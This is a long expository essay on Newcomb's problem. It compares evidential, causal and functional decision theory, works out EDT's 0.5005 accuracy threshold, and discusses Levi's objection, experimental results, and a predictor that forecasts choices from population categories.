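# When One-Boxing Fails: How Newcomb's Problem Changes with the Predictor's Accuracy, Its Method and the Chooser's Utilities

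## Newcomb's problem and the rules that decide it

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. A chooser faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and she keeps the contents. Before she chooses, a predictor has examined her and forecast her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left that box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The chooser knows all of this, and knows that the predictor is usually right, but she does not know which forecast it made.

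The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first discussion of it in 1969. Nozick's original had two opaque boxes; Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, make the $1,000 visible for ease of exposition, as most writers now do, and the structure stays the same. The payoffs are:

| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
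| --- | --- | --- |
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column, two-boxing is $1,000 better than one-boxing. An act dominates another if it gives a better result in every state the chooser considers, so two-boxing dominates. But if the predictor is good, few choosers end up in the top right or bottom left cell, so most one-boxers leave with $1,000,000 and most two-boxers with $1,000. Nozick was interested in this conflict between two standard principles of choice, which are to take the dominant act and to maximise expected utility.

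Newcomb's story is fantastical, but realistic decisions could share its structure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the essential feature is that an inferior act correlates with a good state that it does nothing to bring about. Spencer's *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of a 2018 essay collection of that name, suggests that realistic cases might arise in monetary policy, elections and prisoner's dilemmas.

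### When dominance misleads

Everyone in the debate agrees that dominance reasoning sometimes fails badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a student who reasons that she should not study, because the effort is wasted whether she is going to pass the exam or fail it. Her reasoning fails because studying changes her chance of passing.

Expected utility reasoning can fail as well. Schmidtz and Wright retell a case of Nozick's in which Joe knows that his father is either Stu or Tom. Stu died of a hereditary disease genetically linked to an academic bent, and Tom did not. Joe would rather be an academic than an athlete, but expected utility reasoning could lead him to choose athletics because athletes are less likely to be Stu's children. Nozick thought this would be wild, since nothing Joe does now can change who his father is.

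The chooser's decision is evidence about what is in the opaque box, as the student's studying is evidence about the exam. But it has no influence on the contents, just as Joe's career has none on his parentage. The two main decision theories differ on which of these facts should count.

### Evidential and causal decision theory at 90% accuracy

Let R be the predictor's accuracy, the probability that the forecast is right given the chooser's choice, and assume it is the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. An act's expected utility is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities.

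Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by expected utility conditional on performing them. The weights are the probabilities the chooser would assign to each forecast on learning that she had performed the act:

V(one box) = R × $1,000,000 + (1 − R) × $0

V(both boxes) = (1 − R) × $1,001,000 + R × $1,000

At R = 0.9, the expected payoff is $900,000 for one-boxing and $100,100 + $900 = $101,000 for two-boxing. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing, by a margin of $799,000.

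Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by the expected value of what they cause, holding fixed what they cannot affect. The forecast lies in the past, so its probability has to be the same in both calculations. Write p for the chooser's probability that the million is already in the box:

U(one box) = p × $1,000,000

U(both boxes) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is better by exactly $1,000 whatever p is, and the calculation does not involve R. Robert Stalnaker suggested an early formulation of CDT in a 1972 letter, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper later developed it. It uses the probability of the conditional "if she were to take one box, the million would be there." Since the act does not cause the forecast, that conditional is exactly as probable as the corresponding one about taking both boxes. Gibbard and Harper described the quantity EDT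 maximizes as an act's news value, and the quantity CDT maximizes as the act's efficacy in attaining the chooser's goals.

When the chooser is nearly certain which act she will perform, EDT and CDT differ mainly in the value they give the other act. Suppose R = 0.9 and she is nearly certain that she will take both boxes. She should then put p at about 0.1, and two-boxing is worth about $101,000 under both theories. One-boxing is worth $900,000 under EDT, because people who one-box usually find the million, but about $100,000 under CDT, because taking one box would not put the million in a box that is probably empty. If she is instead nearly certain that she will one-box, that act is worth about $900,000 under both theories, while two-boxing is worth $101,000 under EDT and about $901,000 under CDT.

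Schmidtz and Wright trace the same dispute to how one draws the table. If the columns are "forecast one-boxing" and "forecast two-boxing", two-boxing dominates. If they are "predictor correct" and "predictor mistaken", neither act dominates, and a 90% chance of being in the first column makes one-boxing look like the obvious choice. Both tables describe the situation correctly. Schmidtz and Wright conclude that the right choice depends on what the chooser knows about causes. She should take both boxes if she knows that her choice has no bearing on the contents, but she has reason to take only one if she cannot rule out an influence.

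### Functional decision theory and the best policy in advance

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, treats a choice as the output of a decision procedure and recommends the output with the best results, counting everything that depends on that output. If the predictor makes its forecast by working out what the chooser's procedure will output, the forecast also depends on that output, and FDT recommends one-boxing. For other predictors, its recommendation depends on how they make their forecasts.

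One can also ask which disposition a person would want to have before the problem begins. The ex ante optimal policy is the way of choosing that has the highest expected payoff from that standpoint. At R = 0.9, someone who settles on one-boxing before the examination can expect $900,000, and someone who settles on two-boxing can expect $101,000. These are EDT's figures, but here a causal decision theorist can accept them if the predictor detects and responds to the policy, because a policy that exists before the examination can help cause the forecast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a partial truce in which causal decision theorists may hold that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box, but irrational to one-box once the boxes are on the table.

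### What the standard problem assumes

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Neal (2026) gives thirteen conditions for a genuine Newcomb problem. He says the philosopher James Joyce gave five in 2018. Some of Neal's conditions rule out magic and trivial cases. The predictor belongs to the physical world and cannot see the future, and the chooser is free to reconsider right up to the end. The pool of participants must include both one-boxers and two-boxers, since a predictor who met only one kind would need no skill. Four assumptions matter most, and the interesting variants drop or modify one of them.

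- The predictor fills the boxes before the choice, and nobody can change the contents afterwards. Neal adds that the chooser then has ample time to think, because anything she thought before that point could have influenced the forecast causally. Joyce has a matching condition on when the boxes receive their contents.
- The accuracy figure applies to this chooser, whatever else she knows. It is not enough that the predictor is right about 90% of people. She may know that she lives in Paris, that she has a headache or that she hated her decision theory course, and she may notice a first inclination towards one box. None of this may shift her probability that the forecast matches her act. In symbols, Pr(C | A and B) = R for either act A, where C is the event that the forecast is correct and B is everything she knows. Joyce lets the figure differ between one-boxers and two-boxers; Neal usually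 keeps it equal for simplicity.
- The chooser is certain of being the real participant, the person who will receive the money. This usually goes unsaid. Neal raises it only when he comes to predictors that simulate people's thoughts, and he allows that some readers may think a chooser with doubts on this point is no longer facing Newcomb's problem.
- Only the chooser's own money matters, and only in this one episode. She does not care what other participants receive or what the predictor loses, and she has no reputation to build for a later round. Neal also makes utility proportional to money, which is a convenience: with a different utility function one could adjust the sums and recover the same problem.

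Accounts of the problem differ on some minor details. Joyce's conditions have the predictor examine the participant's brain state. Neal thinks this is too narrow, since a predictor might work from a person's history instead. Nozick stipulated that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who chooses at random. Neal sees no reason for this rule and compares it to penalising people who think about logarithms. The rule hardly matters for most purposes, because neither of the usual arguments gives anyone a reason to choose at random.

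Requiring the accuracy figure to hold whatever else the chooser knows is a stronger condition than it looks. EDT one-boxes only because the choice is evidence about the forecast, and other knowledge can make that evidence worthless. For example, a colleague's wet umbrella is good evidence that the pavement outside is wet, but someone who has already seen the rain learns nothing more about the pavement from the umbrella. The rain causes both, and knowing about the rain screens off the umbrella, which means that, given the rain, the probability of a wet pavement is the same with or without the umbrella.

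A chooser's act could stop being evidence about the forecast in the same way. If she knew the fact the predictor relied on, and her choice gave her no further evidence about the forecast, then EDT would use a single probability p for the million in both its sums, as CDT does, and would favor two-boxing by $1,000. Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that reflecting on one's own beliefs and desires has this effect in Newcomb's problem, so that EDT, properly applied, recommends taking both boxes. The standard problem blocks this argument by stipulation. It is much harder to say whether a real predictor could satisfy that stipulation.

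### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The best-known argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up with more money than two-boxers. If two-boxers are the rational ones, why aren't they rich? Neal quotes Arif Ahmed and Huw Price, who argue that the act EDT recommends has a better average return than the act CDT recommends.

The standard causal reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, is that the problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality. Put that baldly, it sounds like an excuse. The numbers make it more persuasive. Take 100 one-boxers and 100 two-boxers, with a predictor who is right about exactly 90 in each group:

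| Contents of the opaque box | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000,000 | 90 people, $1,000,000 each | 10 people, $1,001,000 each |
| Nothing | 10 people, $0 each | 90 people, $1,000 each |

Averaged over each column, one-boxers get $900,000 and two-boxers get $101,000, but within each row two-boxers do better. One-boxers are richer because nine in ten of them faced a full box, an opportunity that, on the causal view, they had before they chose. On that view, comparing the column averages is a bit like judging two investors by their final wealth when one of them began with an inheritance.

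One-boxers can reasonably reply that the inheritance went to them because the predictor expected them to one-box, and that it would have gone to anyone else expected to do so, whatever theory they held. A rule that predictably leaves its followers with an empty box seems flawed. The causal theorist can grant this and still say that two-boxing is rational given the chooser's circumstances, counting any failure to prepare for the problem as an earlier mistake. The causal theorist is then evaluating the act, while the one-boxer is evaluating the way of choosing that produces it. The argument from riches is strong evidence about the best policy to have in advance, but it does not settle what to do once the box's contents are fixed.

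### The friend behind the box

Two-boxers have a similarly compelling argument. Suppose the back of the opaque box is glass and a friend of the chooser sits behind it. He can see whether the million is there and wants her to leave with as much money as possible, but he may not speak. Whether or not he sees the million, he hopes she takes both boxes, because she will then get $1,000 more. She can work this out without seeing inside the box, so if she one-boxes, she knowingly goes against what a better-informed friend would advise.

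The standard reply is that the friend's advice rests on information that she lacks. He has seen the contents, so her choice gives him no further evidence about them, but it is still evidence for her. EDT also recommends two-boxing to anyone in his position, and Neal notes that advocates of both theories widely favour two-boxing when both boxes are transparent. Schmidtz and Wright would take one box if all they knew was that one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers roughly $100,000, but they would take both if the opaque box became transparent.

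This reply is consistent, but it means that an EDT chooser takes one box while her friend stays silent, even though she knows she would take both on hearing *either* report. She should even pay to keep him silent. If he says nothing, she one-boxes and expects $900,000. If he speaks, she two-boxes and expects $101,000, assuming the predictor's 90% accuracy holds for that choice too. Under EDT, his silence is therefore worth up to $799,000 to her, although it doesn't change what is in the box. Committed one-boxers can accept this. For anyone undecided, it probably counts in favor of CDT, much as two-boxers' smaller winnings count against it.

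### How philosophers divide

Nozick reported that almost everyone he asked found the answer obvious, but that they split almost evenly over what it was. Philosophers still disagree. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, put the question to professional philosophers in its latest survey, in 2020. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 39.0% of the 1,071 who answered accept or lean towards two boxes, 31.2% accept or lean towards one, and 30.8% fall under "other". Another 714 respondents skipped the question or were not familiar enough with the problem to answer. Among those who took a side, about 23% of specialists in decision theory chose one box, compared with 46% of other philosophers. It is hard to know how much weight to give the specialists' view, since studying decision theory may change people's minds or may attract people who already think causally.

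When one-boxing "fails" therefore depends on the decision theory. Under the standard assumptions, CDT always two-boxes, though doubt about being the real participant can move it towards one-boxing. EDT switches to two-boxing when the choice becomes too weak as evidence, which with these payoffs happens once R falls below 0.5005, or when something the chooser knows screens the choice off. FDT switches when the forecast no longer depends on what her decision procedure outputs. The ex ante policy switches when being a one-boxer raises the chance of a full box by less than one in a thousand, because the visible $1,000 is then worth more.

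## A predictor who is often wrong

EDT recommends one-boxing once the predictor's accuracy exceeds 0.5005, while CDT recommends two-boxing at any accuracy. The two theories therefore disagree over almost the whole range from chance to certainty, even when the predictor is often wrong. Neither theory matches the intuitions of people who would switch to one-boxing somewhere within that range.

### The accuracy threshold

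Write M for the possible prize and K for the visible sum. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth R × M. Two-boxing brings in K for certain, and M as well whenever the predictor is wrong, so it is worth (1 − R) × M + K. One-boxing is better if

R × M > (1 − R) × M + K

which rearranges to

R > 1/2 + K/(2M)

With $1,000 and $1,000,000, this gives the figure of 0.5005. Cutting the prize to $10,000, ten times the visible sum, raises it to 0.55. If the prize is no bigger than the visible sum, even a perfect predictor gives EDT no reason to one-box. EDT's values at the usual stakes are:

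| Accuracy | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | $300,000 | $701,000 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Each additional percentage point of accuracy raises the expected value of one-boxing relative to two-boxing by $20,000. Under EDT, a chooser has a strong reason to two-box when the predictor is usually wrong, because two-boxers are then more likely than one-boxers to find the million.

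David Lewis relied on this low threshold in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979). He imagines two prisoners who may each take a visible thousand, and who each receive a million only if the other leaves his thousand alone. The other prisoner's choice replaces the forecast, and EDT and CDT disagree as long as it matches the first prisoner's choice slightly more than half the time. Lewis would take the thousand however alike the two prisoners are.

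The 0.5005 cutoff assumes that utility is proportional to money. In his 1974 reply to *Scientific American* readers' letters about the puzzle, printed in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, Nozick points out that a different utility function would give a different cutoff. The change is usually small. If utility is proportional to the square root of the money, for example, the cutoff is about 0.508.

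### Unequal accuracies

A predictor may be better at spotting two-boxers than one-boxers. Let R1 be the probability that it forecasts correctly given that the chooser one-boxes, and R2 the same probability given that she two-boxes. One-boxing is then worth R1 × M and two-boxing (1 − R2) × M + K, so EDT one-boxes if

R1 + R2 > 1 + K/M

This is equivalent to Lewis's version, which requires the average of the two accuracies to exceed 0.5005 at the usual stakes. The condition is easier to understand as R1 − (1 − R2) > K/M. The left-hand side is the chance that a one-boxer finds the million minus the chance that a two-boxer does. EDT recommends one-boxing when that gap is larger than one in a thousand, and the predictor's accuracy does not otherwise matter.

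If R1 = 0.2 and R2 = 0.9, the predictor is wrong about four one-boxers in five, so anyone who one-boxes has an 80% chance of leaving with nothing. EDT still recommends one-boxing, since it is worth $200,000 and two-boxing $101,000. This looks less odd if one compares the options as lotteries than if one thinks of one-boxing as trusting the predictor. One-boxing gives a 20% chance of $1 million, while two-boxing gives a 10% chance of $1 million plus a sure $1,000. Most people would probably pay $1,000 to double their chance of $1 million if paying really did double it, and a causal theorist objects only to the claim that one-boxing does this.

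### Levi's objection

Descriptions of Newcomb's problem often say only that the predictor is usually right. Levi (1975), in *Newcomb's many problems*, objected that this does not determine the probabilities EDT needs. According to Neal, Levi took "highly accurate" to mean that most forecasts are correct overall, and a predictor can achieve that without being able to tell one-boxers from two-boxers.

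Suppose 950 people in every 1,000 two-box. A predictor who always forecasts two-boxing is right 95% of the time. A second predictor, who is right about 25 of the 50 one-boxers and 925 of the 950 two-boxers, is also right 95% of the time.

| | One-boxers who find the million | Two-boxers who find the million | Correct forecasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always forecasts two-boxing | 0 of 50 | 0 of 950 | 950 |
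| Has some skill | 25 of 50 | 25 of 950 | 950 |

With the first predictor, one-boxing is worth nothing and two-boxing is worth $1,000, so EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes. With the second, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing about $27,000, so EDT recommends one-boxing, even though both predictors have the same overall accuracy.

Schmidtz and Wright report a related point of Levi's. "Right 90% of the time" might naturally mean that 90% of the people who receive a given forecast fulfil it. That is the probability of the choice given the forecast, but EDT needs the probability of the forecast given the choice. These probabilities can differ greatly. For example, a predictor might examine 100,000 people and forecast one-boxing for only ten of them, nine of whom do one-box. Of the remaining 99,990, 90% two-box as forecast and 9,999 one-box. Both kinds of forecast are 90% reliable,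 but only nine of the 10,008 one-boxers find the million, so one-boxing has an expected value of about $899. Two-boxing has an expected value of about $1,011, so EDT recommends it.

The standard reply is that the problem should specify accuracy conditional on each choice. Neal thinks this is the natural reading anyway, because it describes the predictor's skill and does not depend on how many people choose each way. The physicist David Wolpert and the author Gregory Benford argue in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010) that the two standard recommendations rest on different assumptions about how choice and prediction relate. Under one of these assumptions, as Neal reads them, the choice and the prediction are statistically independent. Neal similarly replies that this removes the problem's defining feature, that the predictor has some skill. CDT also requires only causal independence,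 not statistical independence.

The reply works for a stipulated problem. It helps less if someone knows only the predictor's track record, because she would still need to ask how the errors divide between one-boxers and two-boxers. How much this matters depends on the error rate and the size of the smaller group. Suppose 30% of people one-box and the predictor is wrong 10% of the time. Even in the worst case, where every error falls on the one-boxers, it predicts two-thirds of them and all of the two-boxers correctly, which is easily enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing. Levi's objection can only reverse EDT's answer when the smaller group is about as rare as the predictor's mistakes, as in both of the examples above.

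### Nozick's predictor at 60%

Nozick claimed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. At that accuracy, the expected payoff that EDT assigns to one-boxing is $199,000 higher than the one it assigns to two-boxing. If Nozick is right, EDT therefore recommends a choice that nobody would make.

"Everyone" is too strong, as Nozick's own correspondence shows. Many of the readers who wrote to *Scientific American* in favor of one-boxing had calculated the cutoff, and said they would take only the opaque box if the predictor was right with probability at least .5005. According to Gardner's column, 89 of the first 148 letters favored taking one box, 37 favored taking both, and the rest favored cheating or rejected the problem. But people who write to a mathematics column are hardly typical, and Nozick may well have been right about most people.

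The diminishing value of money could explain the intuition at an accuracy of 0.6 only if the chooser's utility curve were extreme. One of the letter writers, the political scientist William Riker, suggested that people who disagree about Newcomb's problem simply have different utility curves. If a further $1,000 means almost nothing to someone who already has the $1,000,000, the threshold reaches 0.6 only when $1,000 is worth a third as much to her as $1,000,000.

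We can also test directly whether a person's taste for money and risk explains why she would two-box when the predictor is 60% accurate, by offering her a choice between two lotteries with no predictor involved. The first gives a 60% chance of $1 million, and the second gives a sure $1,000 plus a 40% chance of $1 million. This test is in the spirit of Nozick's reply to Riker that people who disagree about the boxes need not disagree about ordinary gambles. If she picks the first lottery, as most people presumably would, her taste for money and risk does not explain why she takes both boxes. She is treating the link between her choice and the million as irrelevant because it isn't causal.

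That is an intuition against EDT, and it shouldn't be dismissed just because EDT is about how people should choose rather than how they do, since decision theorists on both sides appeal to intuitions about cases. However, many of the same people would presumably one-box at 0.99, which counts against CDT. Someone with both intuitions follows neither theory, and if either theory is right, at least one of the intuitions is mistaken. It would help to know what produces them.

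### What people choose in experiments

In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tested Newcomb's problem on 40 people. They told the participants that a computer program had predicted their choices from an existing database, and how often it had been right. The program was fictitious. Twenty-six people (65%) took one box and 14 took both. Shafir and Tversky thought there was no good reason to one-box in this setting, and attributed the result to "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if their choice could influence the outcome without believing that it can.

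The design limits what one can conclude. The participants had little time, and stakes of about a dollar gave them little reason to think hard, although in theory the stakes should not matter because EDT's threshold depends on the ratio of the two sums and not on their size. The accuracy was invented, so anyone who doubted the program faced a different problem from the one described. With only 40 people, a result of 65% is compatible with anything from an even split to about 80%.

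Later work suggests that the wording matters a great deal. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two online experiments about a machine that predicts whether a game-show contestant will refuse $1,000. In the first, 84.8% of 99 participants refused the money, which is equivalent to one-boxing. In the second, only 33.7% of 92 did. The second version added a sentence saying the machine collected its information before the show. It also used a different recruitment site, and its comprehension questions covered all four possible outcomes, while those in the first covered only the two in which the machine is right. The researchers suspect that the comprehension questions made most of the difference, because Shafir and Tversky had also described a program that used earlier data and still found a majority of one-boxers.

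These results also need some caution. The researchers excluded about 71% of the people they recruited in each experiment, mostly for failing attention or comprehension checks, and several things changed at once, so nobody can say which one mattered. Still, the proposed explanation fits Nozick's case quite well. The researchers suggest that people tend to treat a very strong correlation as if it were causal, and stop doing so when something draws their attention to the outcomes where the predictor is wrong. A predictor who errs four times in ten draws attention to those outcomes without any comprehension questions. If this is right, the one-boxing intuition at high accuracy comes from a mistake about causes, and the two-boxing intuition at 0.6 is more trustworthy.

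An evidential theorist could give the opposite explanation, that people ignore a mediocre predictor and forget how much a small edge is worth when the prize is a million. The experiments do not rule this out, since the two online ones varied the presentation but not the accuracy or the sums. A useful experiment would pose the same problem at accuracies of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.99, and at several ratios of K to M. No published experiment seems to have done this.

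### The argument from continuity

Suppose someone takes both boxes when the predictor's accuracy is 0.6 and one box when it is 0.99. If the accuracy rises from 0.6 one percentage point at a time, then at each step the prediction has already been made, and the choice doesn't influence it but is some evidence about it. The argument is that if no accuracy between 0.51 and 1 makes the problem different in kind, the right choice should be the same throughout.

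A two-boxer can use this argument by starting from 0.6, where taking both boxes seems obvious, and working upwards, and a one-boxer can use it by starting from 0.99 and working downwards. It isn't a problem for EDT, which recommends one-boxing over the entire range, or for CDT, which recommends two-boxing over it. It is a problem only for people who want to keep both intuitions. In his reply to readers, Nozick said that anyone who settles a hard case by comparing it with an easy one must also explain why the hard case *seems* harder. The two-boxer could offer the experimental explanation above, and the one-boxer could say that people underrate small edges.

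But two cases can call for different verdicts without differing in kind. People cancel a picnic at an 80% chance of rain and go ahead at 20%, though no probability in between marks a difference in kind. The decision changes when one consideration outweighs the other. This leaves open whether a sensible set of weights could put the switch between 0.6 and 0.99.

It can, but only just. Nozick later proposed a decision theory that combines causal and evidential considerations. Suppose a chooser gives EDT's comparison a weight w and CDT's a weight 1 − w. EDT favors one-boxing by (2R − 1) × M − K, and CDT favors two-boxing by K, so on balance she one-boxes if

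w × (2R − 1) × M > K

At the usual stakes, two-boxing at 0.6 requires w to be no more than 0.5%, and one-boxing at 0.99 requires it to be more than about 0.102%. Someone who gives EDT even 1% of the weight should therefore one-box at 0.6. The mixed pattern is consistent, but only if the weight given to evidential considerations falls in this tiny range, and it's hard to see what would justify such a figure.

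A more natural way to get the same pattern is to keep CDT but drop the assumption that the chooser is certain about causes. As *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports, the philosopher Ninan argued in 2014 that anyone facing Newcomb's problem should give at least a little credence to the possibility that her choice affects the contents. If c is that credence, and the influence would be as strong as the accuracy suggests, CDT favors one-boxing when c × (2R − 1) × M > K. This is the same formula with c in place of w, but c can rise with R. A predictor who works from statistics about similar people might well reach 60%, and nobody would suspect anything stranger. A predictor who is right 99% of the time is much harder to explain, and a chooser might reasonably be more than 0.102% confident that the setup is not what she has been told.

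Many one-boxers probably think this way, and it gives them a good reason to two-box at an accuracy of 0.6 and one-box at 0.99. It does not answer the original question, because the standard problem stipulates that the chooser knows her choice has no influence. If she knows that, c is zero and the predictor's accuracy is irrelevant to CDT.

### A predictor certain to be right

The formulas work the same way at R = 1 as at lower values. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000, while under CDT two-boxing is still worth $1,000 more than one-boxing. Some writers nevertheless treat certainty as a special case. Nozick defended one-boxing with an infallible predictor and two-boxing with a fallible one. This position is attractive because a chooser who is certain the predictor is right can rule out two of the four cells in the payoff table. She will leave with either $1,000,000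 or $1,000, and it seems perverse to choose the act that goes with the smaller sum.

Lewis disagreed. He held that taking the thousand is rational even if the two prisoners are certain they will decide alike, because neither prisoner's choice affects whether he gets his million. The causal theorist can add that a chooser can be sure the predictor will not be wrong and still be able to choose differently. A one-boxer who finds the million could have taken the other $1,000 as well, and the prediction would then have been wrong.

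The philosopher Terence Horgan argued for both sides in terms of what the chooser has the power to do, and the blog post *against newcomb* (thiagovscoelho, 2025) quotes his arguments at length. In the one-boxing argument, the chooser knows that she will act as forecast, whichever act she performs. She therefore has no power to falsify the forecast, and the only outcomes in her power are getting $1,000,000 by taking one box and $1,000 by taking both. The two-boxing argument appeals to dominance, since she has the power to get $1,000 more by taking both boxes, whether the opaque box is full or empty.

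As the chooser considers her options, the first argument holds fixed that the forecast is correct and lets the contents vary, while the second holds the contents fixed and lets the forecast's correctness vary. Horgan connected this difference to two ways of understanding a conditional. We normally say that if the match had not been struck, it would not have lit. In special contexts we also reason backwards, and say that if it had not lit, it would not have been struck. Horgan thought the backward reading was the right one for Newcomb's problem, so that if the chooser had chosen differently, the forecast would have been different. But he could not show that rationality requires this reading, and he eventually called the problem a deep antinomy of practical reason.

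thiagovscoelho rejects the whole setup, on the grounds that nobody could know in advance that her act will match the forecast. Such knowledge would have to come from a mechanism linking the two, and a mechanism that reliable would supposedly leave nothing to deliberate about. This seems too quick. The mechanism might work by tracking the deliberation itself, and a person can still weigh reasons when someone else has worked out where the weighing will lead.

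Horgan's one-boxing argument, whether or not it succeeds, gives little reason to treat R = 1 differently from everything below it. A chooser who reasons backwards from her act can also do so when the predictor is 99% accurate, concluding that the forecast would very probably have been different had she chosen differently. Horgan extended his own argument to that case, and *Two-boxing is irrational* likewise treats infallible and nearly infallible predictors together. Lowering the accuracy from 1 to 0.999999 reduces one-boxing's advantage by $2 under EDT and changes nothing under CDT. Anyone who defends a theory that switches from one box to two at that point needs to explain why such a small change matters so much.

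The best explanation is that a chooser can be rightly certain only if she knows something about how the predictor works, and that knowledge may change the problem. A finite track record cannot make her certain, since two million correct forecasts in a row would still be compatible with an error rate of about one in 670,000. Neal mentions McKay, who asks whether a perfect record might be reason to suspect that choices influence earlier forecasts, and then considers cheating instead. Neal also cites J. L. Mackie, who thought it pointless to ask what to do if the chooser's existing character already determines her choice. Neal himself thinks that even near-perfect accuracy is possible only if the predictor simulates the chooser's thoughts, which would give her reason to doubt that she is the real participant. On all of these views, the important change is in the predictor's method, and it could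 happen at an accuracy well below 1.

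## A predictor who works from statistics about people like you

Car insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident from age and address, without watching that person drive. A predictor could forecast choices in Newcomb's problem in much the same way with present-day methods.

Many philosophers have doubted that anyone could face the problem in real life. J. L. Mackie wrote in 1977 that no conceivable situation satisfies everything the problem seems to specify. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, wrote in 2014 that even the version with a 90% accurate predictor is science fiction and that no real person will ever face it. *Realizing Newcomb's Problem* (Slezak 2013) quotes Richard Jeffrey's late comparison of Newcomb problems to Escher's staircase, which looks sound at every step but cannot exist. In 2018 José Luis Bermúdez argued that none of the proposed real-life examples was a true Newcomb problem.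 He challenged those who disagreed to describe one in full and explain how a rational person could arrive at the probabilities it requires.

Neal presents his August 2026 preprint as an answer to Bermúdez's challenge. The paper argues for CDT throughout, and nobody seems to have published a reply yet.

### Forecasting from categories

Neal's predictor sorts people by ordinary facts, such as where they were born, whether they have taken a philosophy course, how tall they are and how large their brains are. These facts can help predict the choice without influencing it. Height probably has little effect on how people choose, but shorter people are more often women, and men and women may choose differently. For each category, the predictor needs to know what share of the population belongs to it and what proportion of its members would take one box.

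In Neal's two-category example, 80% of people belong to a large category in which 5% one-box, and 20% belong to a small category in which 55% do. The obvious method is to forecast whatever most members of a category do. Out of 10,000 people, the predictor would then be right about 1,100 of the 1,500 one-boxers (73.3%) and 7,600 of the 8,500 two-boxers (89.4%). To get the same accuracy for both, as the standard problem requires, it has to randomise. It forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the small category and for a random 13.9% of the large one:

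| | One-boxers who find the million | Two-boxers who find the million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large category | 55 of 400 | 1,053 of 7,600 |
| Small category | 1,100 of 1,100 | 900 of 900 |
| Everyone | 1,155 of 1,500 (77.0%) | 1,953 of 8,500 (23.0%) |

The predictor now predicts 77.0% of each group correctly, which is the highest equal accuracy these categories allow. Randomising lowers its overall accuracy from 87% to 77%. It only makes the case match the usual description, since EDT doesn't need the accuracies to be equal and would one-box under the obvious method too.

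Finding out how many people in each category one-box is harder, because people may not do what they say they would. Neal's solution is for the predictor to deceive trial participants. It tells them that it has some accuracy R, supports the claim with fake evidence and bribed witnesses, and counts their choices. If those choices don't allow an accuracy of R, it tries a lower figure on new people. Once the claimed and achievable figures match, the predictor can run the problem honestly, and later participants will have good evidence of its actual accuracy. Neal admits that the two figures might never match above the 0.5005 that EDT requires for one-boxing. People told 0.7 might allow only 0.65, people told 0.65 only 0.6, and so on. But he sees little reason why people would become less predictable as the stated accuracy falls.

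There is some evidence that this kind of prediction would work. The program in Shafir and Tversky's experiment was fictitious, but they found afterwards that a simple rule using participants' earlier answers would have correctly classified 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal points out that this probably overstates the rule's accuracy, because they chose and tested it on the same 40 people. Among philosophers who took a side in the PhilPapers survey, decision theory specialists were about half as likely as the others to choose one box. With 20 yes-or-no facts about each person there are over a million categories, too many to collect statistics on each one separately, but a model with only pairwise interactions needs just 231 parameters. An accuracy well above 0.5005 therefore seems feasible.

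### What the chooser knows about her category

Suppose the chooser knows all the figures in the two-category example but does not know which category she is in. This is plausible if the categories depend on something like brain volume. Before choosing, she gives herself a 20% chance of being in the small category, where every box is full. If she takes one box, that chance rises to 73%, because 1,100 of the 1,500 one-boxers are in the small category. If she takes both, it falls to 11%. Her choice is evidence about her category, which determines how likely the million is.

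In general, let w be a category's share of the population, q the proportion of its members who one-box, and p the probability that the predictor forecasts one-boxing for a member. For a chooser who doesn't know her category,

Pr(correct | one-boxing) = sum of (p × q × w) ÷ sum of (q × w)

where both sums run over all the categories. Multiplying p by q is legitimate because the forecast and the choice are independent within a category: the predictor randomises without regard to her choice, and she chooses without seeing the result. The right-hand side is the predictor's overall accuracy for one-boxers, which is R by design. The same reasoning gives R for two-boxers, so the stated accuracy applies to her. In the example, EDT values one-boxing at $770,000 and two-boxing at $231,000.

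If she learns her category and how the predictor treats it, this evidence disappears. In the large category she has a 13.9% chance of the million whatever she does, so one-boxing is worth $139,000 and two-boxing $140,000. In the small category the figures are $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. EDT now recommends taking both boxes in either case, as CDT did all along. One-boxers win much more on average across the whole population, but within each category two-boxers average $1,000 more. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

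Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, tell a story that illustrates this, though they meant it as an argument for one-boxing. Cassandra, an oracle who is right 99% of the time, has interviewed two game-show contestants. The first, a single parent, takes one box and wins the million while the second contestant's classmates scoff at her. The second is a graduate student in philosophy, and Cassandra asked her only about her studies. She takes both boxes, finds the opaque one empty, and mutters that she would have got nothing if she had taken only that box.

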